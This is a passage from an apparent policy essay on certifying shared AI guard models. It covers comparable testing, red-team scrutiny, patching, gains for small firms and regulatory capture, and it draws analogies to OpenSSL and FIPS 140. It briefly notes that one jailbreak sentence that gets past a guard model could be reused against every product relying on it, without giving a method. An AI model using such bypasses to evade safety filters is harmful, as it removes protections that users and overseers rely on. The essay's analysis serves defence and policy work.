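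The certifier would also have to act quickly. Attackers had to break ROCA keys one at a time, but anyone can copy a sentence that gets past a guard model and use it against every product that relies on that model.

### The case for shared certified components

Certification could add to the advantages of shared components by making them easier to compare. Developers publish scores for guard models on different test sets and under different policies, so a buyer can't easily tell which model is better. A laboratory could make the comparison meaningful by testing them all on the same requests, with thresholds set to produce the same rate of false alarms. The Frontier Hazard Tracker already does something like this for general-purpose models. Buyers would still need to consider the margins of error. A guard model with 60 misses in 3,000 requests and another with 75, tested on separate samples,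 could be equally good.

Sharing a component also draws more scrutiny to it. Gray Swan has more than 23,000 people looking for ways to break AI systems. If they found a weakness in a guard model that 1,000 companies used, one report could protect the customers of all 1,000. If each company wrote its own filter, most of the filters would never get that much attention. But wide use doesn't guarantee scrutiny, as OpenSSL showed before Heartbleed. A certifier could make funding for maintenance a condition of the certificate, which FIPS 140 never did.

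A flaw in a shared component has to be corrected only once, but how quickly the correction reaches users depends on how they run the component. If the vendor hosts the guard model, it can update every customer at once, much as a few hosting companies did when they patched their machines against Heartbleed. A company that has downloaded the model has to install the new version itself, and some never will. However, if the vendor hosts the model, a failure on its side could disable the model for every customer at once.

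Small developers would probably gain the most. Desai warns that assessments too expensive for smaller firms will leave gaps across the market. A start-up with five employees can't collect thousands of harmful requests, have experts label them and keep its own filter up to date. But it could install a certified guard model and follow the instructions, as a firewall maker can embed OpenSSL's validated module. The result might be worse than the best filter a large company could build, but much better than no filter or an untested one.

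Many products might still miss the same requests. A regulator could reduce this danger by certifying several guard models and publishing how often they fail on the same requests. It could also let developers use an uncertified filter if they showed that it did at least as well on the same tests, an exception that FIPS 140 did not make for OpenSSL 1.1.

Certifying a free guard model would cost money, and OpenSSL's history suggests that the model's users would wait for one another to pay. The six companies that signed the White House accord could afford it and have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But a CDT paper that Bogen co-wrote warns about capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them, and about "regulatory moats" that keep competitors out. If the largest developers paid for the shared guard model and wrote the test, smaller ones would depend on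 their competitors' definition of harm.
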